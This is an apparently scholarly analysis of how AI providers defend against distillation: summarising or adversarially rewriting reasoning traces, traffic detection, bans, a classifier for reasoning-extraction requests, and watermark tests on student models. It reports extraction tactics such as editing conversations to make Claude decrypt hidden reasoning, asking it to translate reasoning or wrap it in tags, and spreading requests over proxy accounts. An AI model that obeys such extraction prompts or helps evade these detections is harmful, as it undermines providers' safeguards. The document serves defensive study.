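A summary gives customers some account of how the model reached its answer. The best-known measurement of what summaries leave out comes from Anthropic's October 2026 announcement about its defences. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news article by 许, reports that Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 8.6 points, or 43 problems.

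This test is much more relevant to a commercial dispute than a school mathematics test, because companies buy models to fix software. A score of 71.8% is high, but it is hard to interpret without the student's score before training.

| Student's score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (assumed) | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 42% |
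| 70% (assumed) | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

The summaries would still help a company a great deal if its model starts at 60%, but hardly at all if it starts at 70%.

Training after distillation could also change the result. Javaheri and colleagues list an evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among those that tested student models immediately after distillation. If Anthropic did the same in October, the 8.6 points may shrink once a competitor trains the student further with reinforcement learning.

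In OpenAI's comparison on coding and defensive security, exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. O'Shei describes this training as lightweight, so a longer run might close the gap.

Javaheri and colleagues found that in mathematics, after further reinforcement learning, student models trained on the visible outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well as students trained on those models' full hidden reasoning traces. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026) as showing that hidden reasoning can be partly reconstructed.

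The argument behind their result is that a copied trace can differ from the original as long as it teaches the student to solve some new problems occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. An accurate summary of the main steps may be enough, even if it omits most of the calculations.

The students in that experiment had at most 3 billion parameters, and Javaheri and colleagues chose not to target the providers' strongest models. Their main comparisons use harder mathematics problems because they expect copiers to target those. On easy problems, students trained on summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier ability than those trained on full traces. So the experiment does not rule out that summaries give lasting protection in long programming tasks, where a student has to learn when to run a test or abandon an approach. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries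 to reveal a lot there too, because an agent produces many visible intermediate outputs.

These results suggest that summaries make a simple copy worse and give the competitor more work. They probably do not prevent a well-equipped company from learning how the teacher solves problems with checkable answers.

### Rewriting a finished trace

Rewriting aims to give customers a complete explanation that works poorly as training data. Ma and colleagues use two models. The teacher solves the problem normally, then a rewriter model rewords the solution before the customer receives it. The researchers want the accuracy of a student model trained on the rewritten solutions to fall by more than a large margin δ, and the teacher's accuracy to fall by no more than a small margin ε.

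In the simplest version, they ask the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the final answer. They then search for a better instruction:

1. A language model proposes several new instructions, based on the scores of earlier ones.
2. The rewriter applies each instruction to 100 solved GSM8K problems.
3. Three small proxy students train on the rewritten solutions and take a test of 100 other problems.
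4. Each instruction gets a score equal to the proxies' average loss of accuracy, compared with training on the original solutions.
5. The best instruction also gets several variations, and the search continues for five rounds.

The winning instruction doesn't mention distillation. It asks for an obscure, formal and densely technical vocabulary that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

Ma and colleagues also tried to calculate harmful changes directly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They repeatedly shifted a trace's embeddings in the direction that would raise a proxy student's loss:

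Eₖ₊₁ = Π(Eₖ + α sign(∇L))

Here Eₖ contains the embeddings after k shifts, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π keeps the result close to the original. After ten shifts, the method replaced each altered embedding with the nearest real token. It left the final answer unchanged. Like antidistillation sampling, the method uses gradients. It worked less well than a written instruction, perhaps because small numerical shifts towards nearby tokens cannot reorganise an argument.

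With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 as the teacher and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss as the rewriter, the optimised instruction had a very large effect.

| Student | Test | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
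| Llama, 1 billion | MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The students learned little more from the rewritten reasoning than from the answers alone. Larger, instruction-tuned students with 4 and 8 billion parameters also did worse when trained on the rewritten traces than on the originals.

Rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because Ma and colleagues used a rewriter about 17 times as large as the teacher, and it corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so the results with an equally capable rewriter and teacher are more relevant. The next table uses GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

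| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher, before and after rewriting | Student, full and rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7%, 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7%, 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7%, 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5%, 19.9% |

When the 120-billion-parameter model rewrote its own solutions, the teacher lost 0.2 points and the student lost 34.6. Against a passive student, this is a far better trade-off than antidistillation sampling achieved on the same kind of problem, where the teacher lost 5 points and the student lost 23. This supports changing the teacher's words only after it has finished. However, the provider must generate each trace twice, which adds cost and delay.

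It is less clear why the rewritten traces are so hard to learn from. If the vocabulary were the cause, a teacher that wrote that way from the start should also be hard to learn from. Ma and colleagues instructed the teacher to do this, but the student stayed within 3% of its usual accuracy. The teacher may have ignored much of the instruction. Or the rewriter may have merged or dropped steps while making the language more formal, in which case both the missing information and the strange wording hurt the students.

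Jiang found that paraphrasing the teacher's solutions barely affected the student, and concludes that a change which keeps a response's meaning and correctness also keeps most of its value for training. Ma and colleagues say that their rewriting keeps the meaning too, yet it removed most of that value. Jiang's paraphrasing was not meant to harm the student, whereas Ma and colleagues searched for a rewriting instruction that would. Their result is a good reason to doubt that all faithful rewording is harmless, unless their rewriting was less faithful than they believe.

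### Changing the order of the steps

PART, a defence by Ding, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2025), makes more limited changes. Ma and colleagues describe it as removing the passages where the model talks to itself and moving each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning for it. A trace about the pencils might contain "Let me see. 60 ÷ 12 is 5, so the school needs 5 boxes. Wait, is that right? Yes." PART would turn this into something like "The school needs 5 boxes, because 60 ÷ 12 is 5."

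A person can check either version equally well, but the order affects what a student model learns, because it reads and writes from left to right. Let w be the working for one step and c its conclusion. In the usual order, training raises log p(w | x) + log p(c | x, w), so the student learns to calculate first. In the reversed order, it raises log p(c | x) + log p(w | x, c). The first term now trains the student to give the conclusion before doing the calculation, which is the same difficulty as training on answers alone, but at every step. On a new problem, the student may then write a guess and justify it afterwards.

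Removing the self-talk could also make copying harder, because a student model can learn from those passages when to recheck a result and try again. Customers who only want to follow the final argument lose little without them.

Ma and colleagues judge that PART preserves meaning better than antidistillation sampling or DOGe but has only a limited effect on students. This makes sense, because the more information a defence keeps in a trace, the more a student can learn from it. A competitor could also restore the usual order, since each conclusion is still next to its working.

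### Students that clean rewritten traces

Ma and colleagues tested their optimised rewriting against two kinds of adaptive student. One reworded the traces with Parrot, a paraphrasing program, before training on them. The other used KPOD, a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. Both did even worse than a student trained on the rewritten traces without either technique.

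KPOD's failure suggests that the harm is in the reasoning itself and not in the filler around it, because giving more weight to damaged steps would make things worse. By contrast, reweighting in Allouah and colleagues' experiments recovered much of what antidistillation sampling had taken away, though their students weighted whole responses.

The Parrot test is weak evidence that the defence resists rewording. Parrot dates from 2021 and, according to Ma and colleagues, tends to destroy the structure of the reasoning. It also harmed students in a related experiment, where the rewriting was meant to add a detectable mark while keeping the traces fit for training. Since Parrot damages even good traces, it can't show whether a paraphraser could repair corrupted ones. Jiang's newer paraphraser did much less harm, so a more capable model would make a better test. The same doubt applies to *Antidistillation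 is Cheap*, whose stylistic corruption survived the older paraphraser DIPPER.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that rewriting has a more basic problem. If a processed trace contains the same information as the original, a competitor should be able to recover a usable approximation of the original, and deliberately subtle text patterns often break when somebody rephrases the text. This is an argument, not a test of trace rewriting, and recovering the information could still be expensive or unreliable, but it means defenders need to show that rewriting works. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested ordinary fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the damage would survive the reinforcement learning that repaired the effects of mild antidistillation sampling.

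A competitor can also discard a rewritten trace and keep only the answer, rather than repair the text. For the small students here, training on answers alone was usually no better than training on the rewritten traces. A company with a strong model of its own could instead use those answers as rewards, just as it could if the provider had removed the traces.

### What users lose

Removing the reasoning trace leaves the customer with an answer but no explanation. If a model calculates the price of some pencils as £15 because it left out a voucher, the customer can see the mistake immediately in the trace. Without the trace, they have to redo the calculation or ask again. A summary may help, but only if it includes the step that went wrong, and on Claude models a different model selects what to include.

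The loss is greater when a model acts on its own for a long time. O'Shei, who objects to OpenAI's restrictions, argues that reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Someone who can read the reasoning can stop the agent before it deletes a database, for example, but may find out too late if they see only its actions. O'Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable. He also objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens.

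Readers appear to lose less when traces are rewritten. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite score 150 traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability.

| Traces | Coherence | Naturalness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Optimised rewriting | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| Simple request to make traces unhelpful | 3.19 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 3.12 | 2.31 | 2.66 |
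| DOGe | 2.91 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

These scores are probably too high for the optimised version, because no human readers took part in the comparison. A language model can easily read dense technical prose, but the winning instruction was to make the text hard for non-specialists, who are also the customers least able to check an answer themselves.

Automatic measures of fluency are worse still. Ma and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is easier for a language model to predict. DOGe's traces scored 1.42, against 2.33 for the originals, because DOGe repeated the same phrases. A provider that relied on perplexity would conclude that the most damaged traces were the most fluent. The useful test would be to plant errors in some solutions and measure how often customers find them in the original, summarised and rewritten versions.

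How much reasoning a provider can hide also depends on its rivals. Javaheri and colleagues expect users to prefer a good model with weak protection to a well-protected one that is harder to use. Summaries help here because they give customers something readable. They reportedly also keep the model from revealing passwords and access keys that appear in its hidden reasoning.

When customers need to see a model's full working, a provider can sometimes refuse to answer questions on the subject. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it from answering cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues write that these reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that field. The safeguards also deny answers to legitimate security researchers. That may be acceptable for a dangerous subject, but a provider could hardly refuse to help with mathematics or ordinary programming.

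## Detecting distillation in account traffic and in finished models

A provider can also try to detect distillation, either by searching its account traffic while a competitor is still collecting responses or by planting a mark in its text and later testing the competitor's finished model for it. Catching a distiller early limits how much text it gets, but a provider with millions of customers will also block some legitimate ones.

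### What distillation looks like in traffic

A single request rarely identifies a distiller. In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt resembling many it had seen in copying campaigns. It tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning, which an ordinary business might also request. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum lists other requests that are just as ambiguous, such as asking a model to critique a chain of reasoning or explain how it grades an answer. Teachers and companies testing their own software make these requests too.

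Providers therefore compare accounts as well as read prompts. Anthropic found that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, traffic on the scale of a large enterprise, and subscriptions with unusual levels of use. They say distillers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

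Distillers can weaken these signals by spreading their requests across many accounts. To collect a million responses, a company with 20,000 accounts needs to make only 50 requests from each. Anthropic found a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, whose operators mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If nine out of ten requests came from such customers, each account would send 500 requests, of which 450 would be ordinary. The provider then has to find what connects the accounts, such as a shared payment card. This is harder when the requests come through a third-party aggregator because, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, aggregators automatically obscure information about their users.

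### Bans, identity checks and blocked requests

许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began. A ban achieves little if the distiller can open another account, so Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often.

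Other measures discourage repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning reportedly get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic has also changed how its API handles "thinking blocks", the encrypted reasoning that customers' software sends back on each turn. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print this reasoning. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails unless the developer has set the API to drop the block and let Claude answer without it.

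The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. A distiller that loses an account therefore can't continue its saved conversations, with their reasoning intact, from a new, unlinked account.

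Honest developers also edit earlier turns when they shorten long conversations, insert reminders for the model, or add a tool halfway through a task. Their software may now produce errors until they adapt it. Dropping the thinking blocks avoids the errors, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because the model may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. According to Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation must also delete every thinking block after the place where that information first appeared, so Claude loses that part of its reasoning.

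Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten a conversation or change its tools midway, which should reduce the disruption. The checks also leave the visible response unchanged, so a distiller can still save it and train on it.

### Altered answers and shared intelligence

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three actions:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act to limit the harm.
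2. Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that the text is worth less to them.
3. Share intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators.

Text-altering defences would reduce accuracy for legitimate users much less if providers altered only suspicious responses. In Allouah and colleagues' test on school mathematics, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 percentage points for everyone. If a provider used it only on flagged requests, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate ones, accuracy for legitimate users would fall by an average of 0.005 percentage points.

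That average hides a serious problem for the few people affected. A customer who receives a subtly altered answer may rely on it, whereas one whose request is blocked at least knows something went wrong. The agencies also report that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider could therefore mislead an honest customer who has no such checks, while the distiller notices the change and discards or cleans the text. Blocking the request seems fairer, although the distiller then knows immediately that the provider has noticed.

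Sharing intelligence helps because each company sees only its own traffic. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that distillers deliberately spread their work over several providers and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks a request. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities.

The US government planned to give AI companies information about distillation campaigns and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about distillers who use proxy accounts to avoid detection. China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

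### What Anthropic measured in October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic published figures on the effect of its measures. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a cut of 90 to 99%.

Besides the checks on thinking blocks, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier has reportedly blocked requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons.

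Checking requests in two stages makes a low false-positive rate easier to reach. Suppose a fast classifier checks every request and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. If a more careful classifier rechecks those and wrongly confirms 5% of them, the combined false-positive rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. The disadvantage is that both classifiers have to catch a distillation request before the provider blocks it.

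A tenfold reduction in extracted reasoning is substantial, especially since full traces teach a student model more than summaries do. But the figure measures only reasoning tokens, and a text-only competitor can still train on the final responses. The figure also covers only the extraction that Anthropic knows about, so it leaves out any distiller who escaped detection both before and after the change. Anthropic describes the evidence as early.

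The amount that remains could still matter. If the measures had cut Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99%, 1.5 to 15 million would have remained, more than the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its students of R1. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not measure the cut in exchanges. But cutting exchanges by 99% would not necessarily reduce a student's gains by 99%.

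The measures also reportedly cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, because it refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Anthropic acknowledges that this gives providers a reason to do nothing. It wants other companies to adopt similar defences because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

### A million wrongly blocked requests

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier wrongly blocks a million of every billion legitimate requests customers send.

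The share of blocked requests that come from distillers depends on how common distillation is. The next table assumes a billion legitimate requests, a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, and a classifier that catches 90% of distillation requests.

| Distillation requests | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
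| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. If a provider's defences work and most distillers leave, the provider's situation matches a lower row of the table, where most blocks affect honest customers. The provider may still have to keep the classifier running, because the distillers could return.

For the same reason, a provider should wait for several blocked requests, not just one, before banning an account. If the classifier made its mistakes at random, a customer with 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, but only about a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked five or more times.

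The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. A company that uses Claude to grade the answers of its customer-service system may send requests that look like distillation all day, so the classifier could flag it repeatedly. The company would then face tighter limits and, under Anthropic's new rule, also pay for the blocked requests. The error rate can therefore be much higher for certain kinds of legitimate work, even if it is below 0.1% overall.

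### Text from ordinary conversations

Even a perfect classifier of distillation requests would miss text that somebody requested for another reason, such as the publicly posted ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna or the transcripts that data vendors resell. A provider may notice that an intermediary is reselling access, but it cannot tell from the traffic whether the intermediary also keeps and sells the responses. Training on the text does not involve the provider's servers, so the provider has to examine the finished model to find this kind of copying.

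### Why providers would plant a mark

It is hard to tell from an ordinary model what text it trained on. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for testing whether particular passages were in a model's training data and finds that most do little better than chance on the pretraining data of large language models. Looking for memorised passages is also unreliable, because a model may fail to reproduce text it trained on, and it may produce a passage that was not in its training data by combining what it learned from other text.

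Similar phrasing is also weak evidence, since many assistants sound alike. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) accepts that accidental similarities in style can support a case but says they cannot replace a signal the provider planted on purpose. With a planted signal, the provider knows what to look for and can estimate how often an unrelated model would show it by chance.

### Green-list watermarks

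Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a widely used signal of this kind in 2023. Their watermark divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model slightly prefer green ones. The division changes from one position to the next. Xu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Take the last few tokens of the text so far and a secret key.
2. Feed them to a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but otherwise looks random. Use the output to choose a green list containing a fraction γ of the vocabulary.
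3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then sample the next token as usual.

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", half the vocabulary is green, and δ is 1. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 2.72, before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Next word | List | Without the watermark | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | Red | 0.50 | 0.27 |
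| good | Green | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| dull | Green | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The chance of a green word rises from 50% to 73%. All three words are reasonable, and "long" might be green after a different phrase, so a reader wouldn't notice a preference for any particular word.

The watermark has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If the text is "7 × 8 =" and the model gives "56" a probability of 0.99, a green token with the remaining 0.01 rises only to about 0.03. This protects correct answers, but arithmetic and other predictable text therefore carry less of the signal. A larger δ strengthens the signal but also makes unsuitable words more likely.

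To test a text, the provider uses its key to work out the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. With T tokens, of which g are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. If γ is 0.5 and 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, chance would produce 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the excess of 200 gives a z of 4. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 30,000 tests.

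The same 52% would be weak evidence in a short text. With 1,000 tokens, z is only about 1.3, which an unmarked text would reach about one time in ten. A provider that tests many models also needs a strict threshold, because if it treated a z of 2 as proof, it would accuse about 23 of every 1,000 unrelated models.

The test assumes the tokens are independent. If a model repeats one phrase 100 times, the hash function produces the same green lists each time, so one coincidence would count 100 times. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their own test by using each run of preceding tokens only once.

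### How a student inherits the watermark

A student trained on sampled text learns the probabilities the teacher sampled from, which the watermark has altered. In the example, "good" and "dull" follow "film was" more often in the training text than they would in unmarked text, so the student learns to write them more often there. It learns similar preferences after other word sequences that recur in the training text. This happens even if the student has no access to the key and nothing indicates that the text is watermarked.

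According to Xu and colleagues, Sander and colleagues (2024) showed that students inherit a weaker form of the signal. Researchers call text that carries the signal "radioactive" because training on it leaves a detectable trace in the model.

The dilution can make the trace very hard to find. Suppose a student trained only on the teacher's text writes 52% green tokens, as in the test above. If only a tenth of its training text came from the teacher and the excess shrank in proportion, it would write 50.2%. The test would then need a million tokens instead of 10,000 to reach the same z. The provider could feasibly generate that many from a model it can download, but doing so through a competitor's API would be expensive and conspicuous.

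### Rewording the text before training

A competitor can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the teacher's responses before training the student on them. Each token's green list depends on the words before it, so rewording can change the list as well as the token. Suppose 60% of the original tokens are green, and rewording changes either the token or the words before it at 80% of positions. The tokens at those positions are then green half the time, so the overall green share falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50%, or 52%. The student inherits only part of this weaker signal.

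Yang and colleagues summarise research, including a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues, showing that paraphrasing before training can remove the inherited signal while the student still learns the teacher's knowledge. Jiang similarly found that ordinary paraphrasing barely lowered the value of a teacher's responses as training material. The competitor has to pay for another model to process all the text, and a poor paraphraser may introduce errors, but a company that can train a leading model can probably afford a good paraphraser.

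A green-list watermark is therefore most useful against a competitor that doesn't know about it or doesn't bother to remove it. Unlike traffic monitoring, it could also catch a company that bought transcripts from a careless vendor.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The ordinary watermark favours every green token equally, regardless of which ones a student would learn from. Xu and colleagues developed antidistillation fingerprinting to leave a stronger trace in the student for the same loss of quality in the teacher's text. It adapts antidistillation sampling to make the student detectable rather than worse.

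The provider again uses a proxy student. Let q(t) be the proxy's probability for token t, and let L be the total probability it gives to green tokens. The provider wants to release tokens that would increase L if the proxy trained on them. The exact score Δ(t) is the same inner product as in antidistillation sampling, with L in place of the proxy's loss.

The green list changes at every position, so the provider can't compute the gradient of L once in advance, and computing the score exactly for each token would be expensive. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that a training step can move each logit equally easily and independently of the others. They prove that this assumption holds exactly when training changes only a final linear layer, but for ordinary training it is an approximation. After dropping a constant that does not affect sampling, they get

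Δ(t) = q(t) × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) × L if t is red

The provider multiplies this score by a strength λ and adds the result to the teacher's logit. Generating each token requires one run of the proxy and no gradient calculation.

In the film example, if the proxy has the same probabilities as the unmarked teacher, L is 0.5. The scores are +0.15 for "good", +0.10 for "dull" and −0.25 for "long". A green word that makes no sense there, such as "Tuesday", has almost no probability and so scores near zero, whereas the ordinary watermark would add the same δ to "Tuesday" as to "good". The scores are also close to zero wherever the proxy is nearly certain of the next token, so the method leaves such text mostly unchanged.

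To test a suspected student, Xu and colleagues give it n different pieces of text and measure the average probability that its next token is green. They can calculate this directly from a downloadable model's logits. With a closed model, they sample one token after each piece of text and count the green ones. If the average is g, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high is no more than

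p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With 10,000 pieces of text, γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, p is about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,000. This is more cautious than the z-test's 1 in 30,000 because the formula gives an upper bound that holds whatever the model's individual probabilities are.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, open-ended dialogue and programming. It gave a better trade-off between text quality and detection than the green-list method on all three, even when the provider did not know the student's architecture. In one comparison on GSM8K with equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green-list method.

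A p-value of 0.01 would be weak evidence for a public accusation, since a provider that tested 200 unrelated models at that threshold could expect up to two false alarms. The tester can strengthen the evidence by collecting more data. By the formula, doubling the number of test texts squares the p-value if the green share stays the same, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001. The ordinary fingerprint would need almost twice as many test texts to match the new one, but the new one is still vulnerable to rewording because its signal depends on the exact tokens.

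### Marks in meaning and behaviour

A student can also inherit a particular association or habit. In their work on rewritten traces, Ma and colleagues watermark the teacher's reasoning by having the rewriter plant an association of the form "trigger = target" in it. The provider later sends the suspected student prompts containing the trigger and checks whether the target appears in its responses.

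Unlike their anti-distillation rewriting, this method is meant to let the student learn well. Ma and colleagues want the student and teacher to keep nearly all their accuracy, and the test to flag nearly all marked students and almost no unmarked ones. They report that the method detects copying reliably from a few queries, with essentially no false alarms, and outperforms earlier watermarks for model outputs. They argue that methods based on token statistics produce enough false alarms for an accused company to plausibly deny copying.

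An unusual association between a trigger and a target can give strong evidence of distillation in a few attempts. Suppose an unmarked model writes the target after the trigger 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. It has about a 1 in 40 million chance of doing so at least five times in ten. But a provider has to measure that 1% on many unrelated models. If it tests 300 unmarked models and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%.

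Ma and colleagues put the mark in the reasoning trace, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer release in full. These companies would have to put the mark in the summary or the final response, where customers are more likely to notice it.

Yang and colleagues tested a habit as a sign of distillation instead. They used a hidden system prompt to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct end its responses with a question about what the user wanted. They then trained student models on those responses and measured how often the students asked such questions without the system prompt.

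In a preliminary test with another teacher, 450 of a student's 452 responses (99.6%) ended in a question mark, compared with 23 of 452 (5.1%) for a student trained on unmarked responses. A few dozen responses would therefore be enough to distinguish the two students.

The main experiment used students from three other developers' model families. The teacher asked such questions in about 91% of the training responses, and the next table shows each student's rate as a share of the teacher's.

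| Student family | Marker rate relative to the teacher |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 88.9% |
| OLMo | 80.9% |
| Qwen | 45.2% |

Students also picked up the habit at a detectable rate when it appeared in only about 20% of the training responses. The same was true of a less obvious marker, advisory phrases such as "In practice, this works best when". Twenty people compared the versions and, on average, rated each within 0.22 points of the unmarked teacher.

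Yang and colleagues also had the paraphrasing model DIPPER reword the prompts before the teacher answered them. The teacher then showed the marker only about 66% as often. After accounting for that drop, students kept between 21% and 112% of the marker, depending on the family. But a competitor would be more likely to reword the responses, a case they left for future work. A habit of ending with a question seems easy to remove once noticed.

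False accusations are a larger problem with this marker than the experiment suggests. Yang and colleagues used students with no previous training as assistants, because an assistant may already ask follow-up questions for other reasons. A commercial competitor's model is an assistant, and its developers may have decided that such questions are helpful. A provider would need a rarer habit, or a secret rule about when the habit appears, to get convincing evidence.

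### What a positive test proves

A positive watermark test is evidence that the student's training data included marked text, or text derived from it. It does not show how the text got there. The developer could have used false accounts, bought transcripts, or collected web pages where people had posted the teacher's responses. The student might also have trained on the output of another model that had learned part of the watermark from the teacher's text.

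To show that a company broke the terms of use, the provider therefore also needs account records. It could use different keys for different groups of customers to narrow down the source, but each key would then mark less text and leave a weaker trace.

The strength of the mark is also a poor measure of how much capability the student gained. A student could learn to end every response with a question from text that taught it no mathematics. Another student, trained on carefully reworded solutions, might gain a lot of skill and show no mark, so a negative test does not clear a suspected company.

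Yang and colleagues argue for watermarks because, in their view, providers cannot realistically block harvesting. Judging by Anthropic's October figures, providers can at least make hidden reasoning much harder to collect. A watermark doesn't itself prevent collection, though the risk of discovery may discourage some companies. The provider has to add it before releasing the text, and can test for it only after the student has learned from the text and is available to query or download. If the student's developer has published the weights, other people may have copies that no court order or contract with the developer can recall.

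## How the security analysis of a deployed model changes

A provider can hide every logit and still give its customers millions of pages of text that can be used to train a copy of the model. Anyone assessing the security of a deployed model therefore needs to estimate how much useful text a competitor could collect, and at what cost.

### What each output exposes

| Asset | What a competitor gets from it | Defences that act on it |
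|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, with no further need for the provider | Ordinary computer security, such as access controls and encryption |
| Token probabilities | Soft labels, and information about the model's final layer | Withholding, rounding or distorting the scores |
| Reasoning trace | How the teacher breaks a problem down and corrects itself | Hiding, summarising or rewriting the trace; altering its words during generation |
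| Final answers | Results, code and explanations to train on, or to check a student's own attempts against | Account limits, refusals on some subjects, text-altering defences, watermarks |
| Tool actions | Which tool the teacher uses next, and how it responds to the result | Account limits and traffic monitoring |

Protecting one asset can leave the others exposed. Anthropic says the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Competitors can learn all three from the items in the bottom three rows, so withholding token probabilities would not have protected these capabilities.

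Tool actions are the hardest to alter safely, because the customer's software carries them out and a wrong command can delete a file. A provider can instead alter the text around these actions. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which showed that in some sessions the API silently adds definitions of nonexistent tools, presumably so that copied transcripts contain false information.

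Hiding a model's logits increases the number of queries needed to recover it exactly. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models on encrypted data, considers a simple classifier on top of features the customer can compute. It estimates that recovering the classifier takes 769 queries with logits and between 12,000 and 200,000 with labels alone, or 16 to 260 times as many. Someone who holds the unencrypted weights needs no queries.

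### Does every useful answer teach a student?

One argument against all defences that act on text is that a student model can learn from any answer that is useful to a customer, so a provider can only stop the learning by making the answer useless.

This is mostly right for a worked proof or a working program, because the customer needs the same steps that a student model would learn from. It also holds to some extent when a defence spoils the explanation but leaves the result correct, since a competitor can use correct results as rewards in reinforcement learning. If a defence makes results less reliable, honest customers have to ask again, and a competitor can do the same.

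But the argument shows only that an answer has some training value, which may be tiny. A competitor whose model already writes good emails would gain almost nothing by training on a polite email to a landlord, even though the email is exactly what the customer needed.

A customer with one tax question needs one answer, but a student model needs thousands of answers on different points to become good at tax, so a quota can leave a competitor short of training text without affecting the customer. Student models also learn far more from the reasoning steps than from the final answer, which is all that many customers need.

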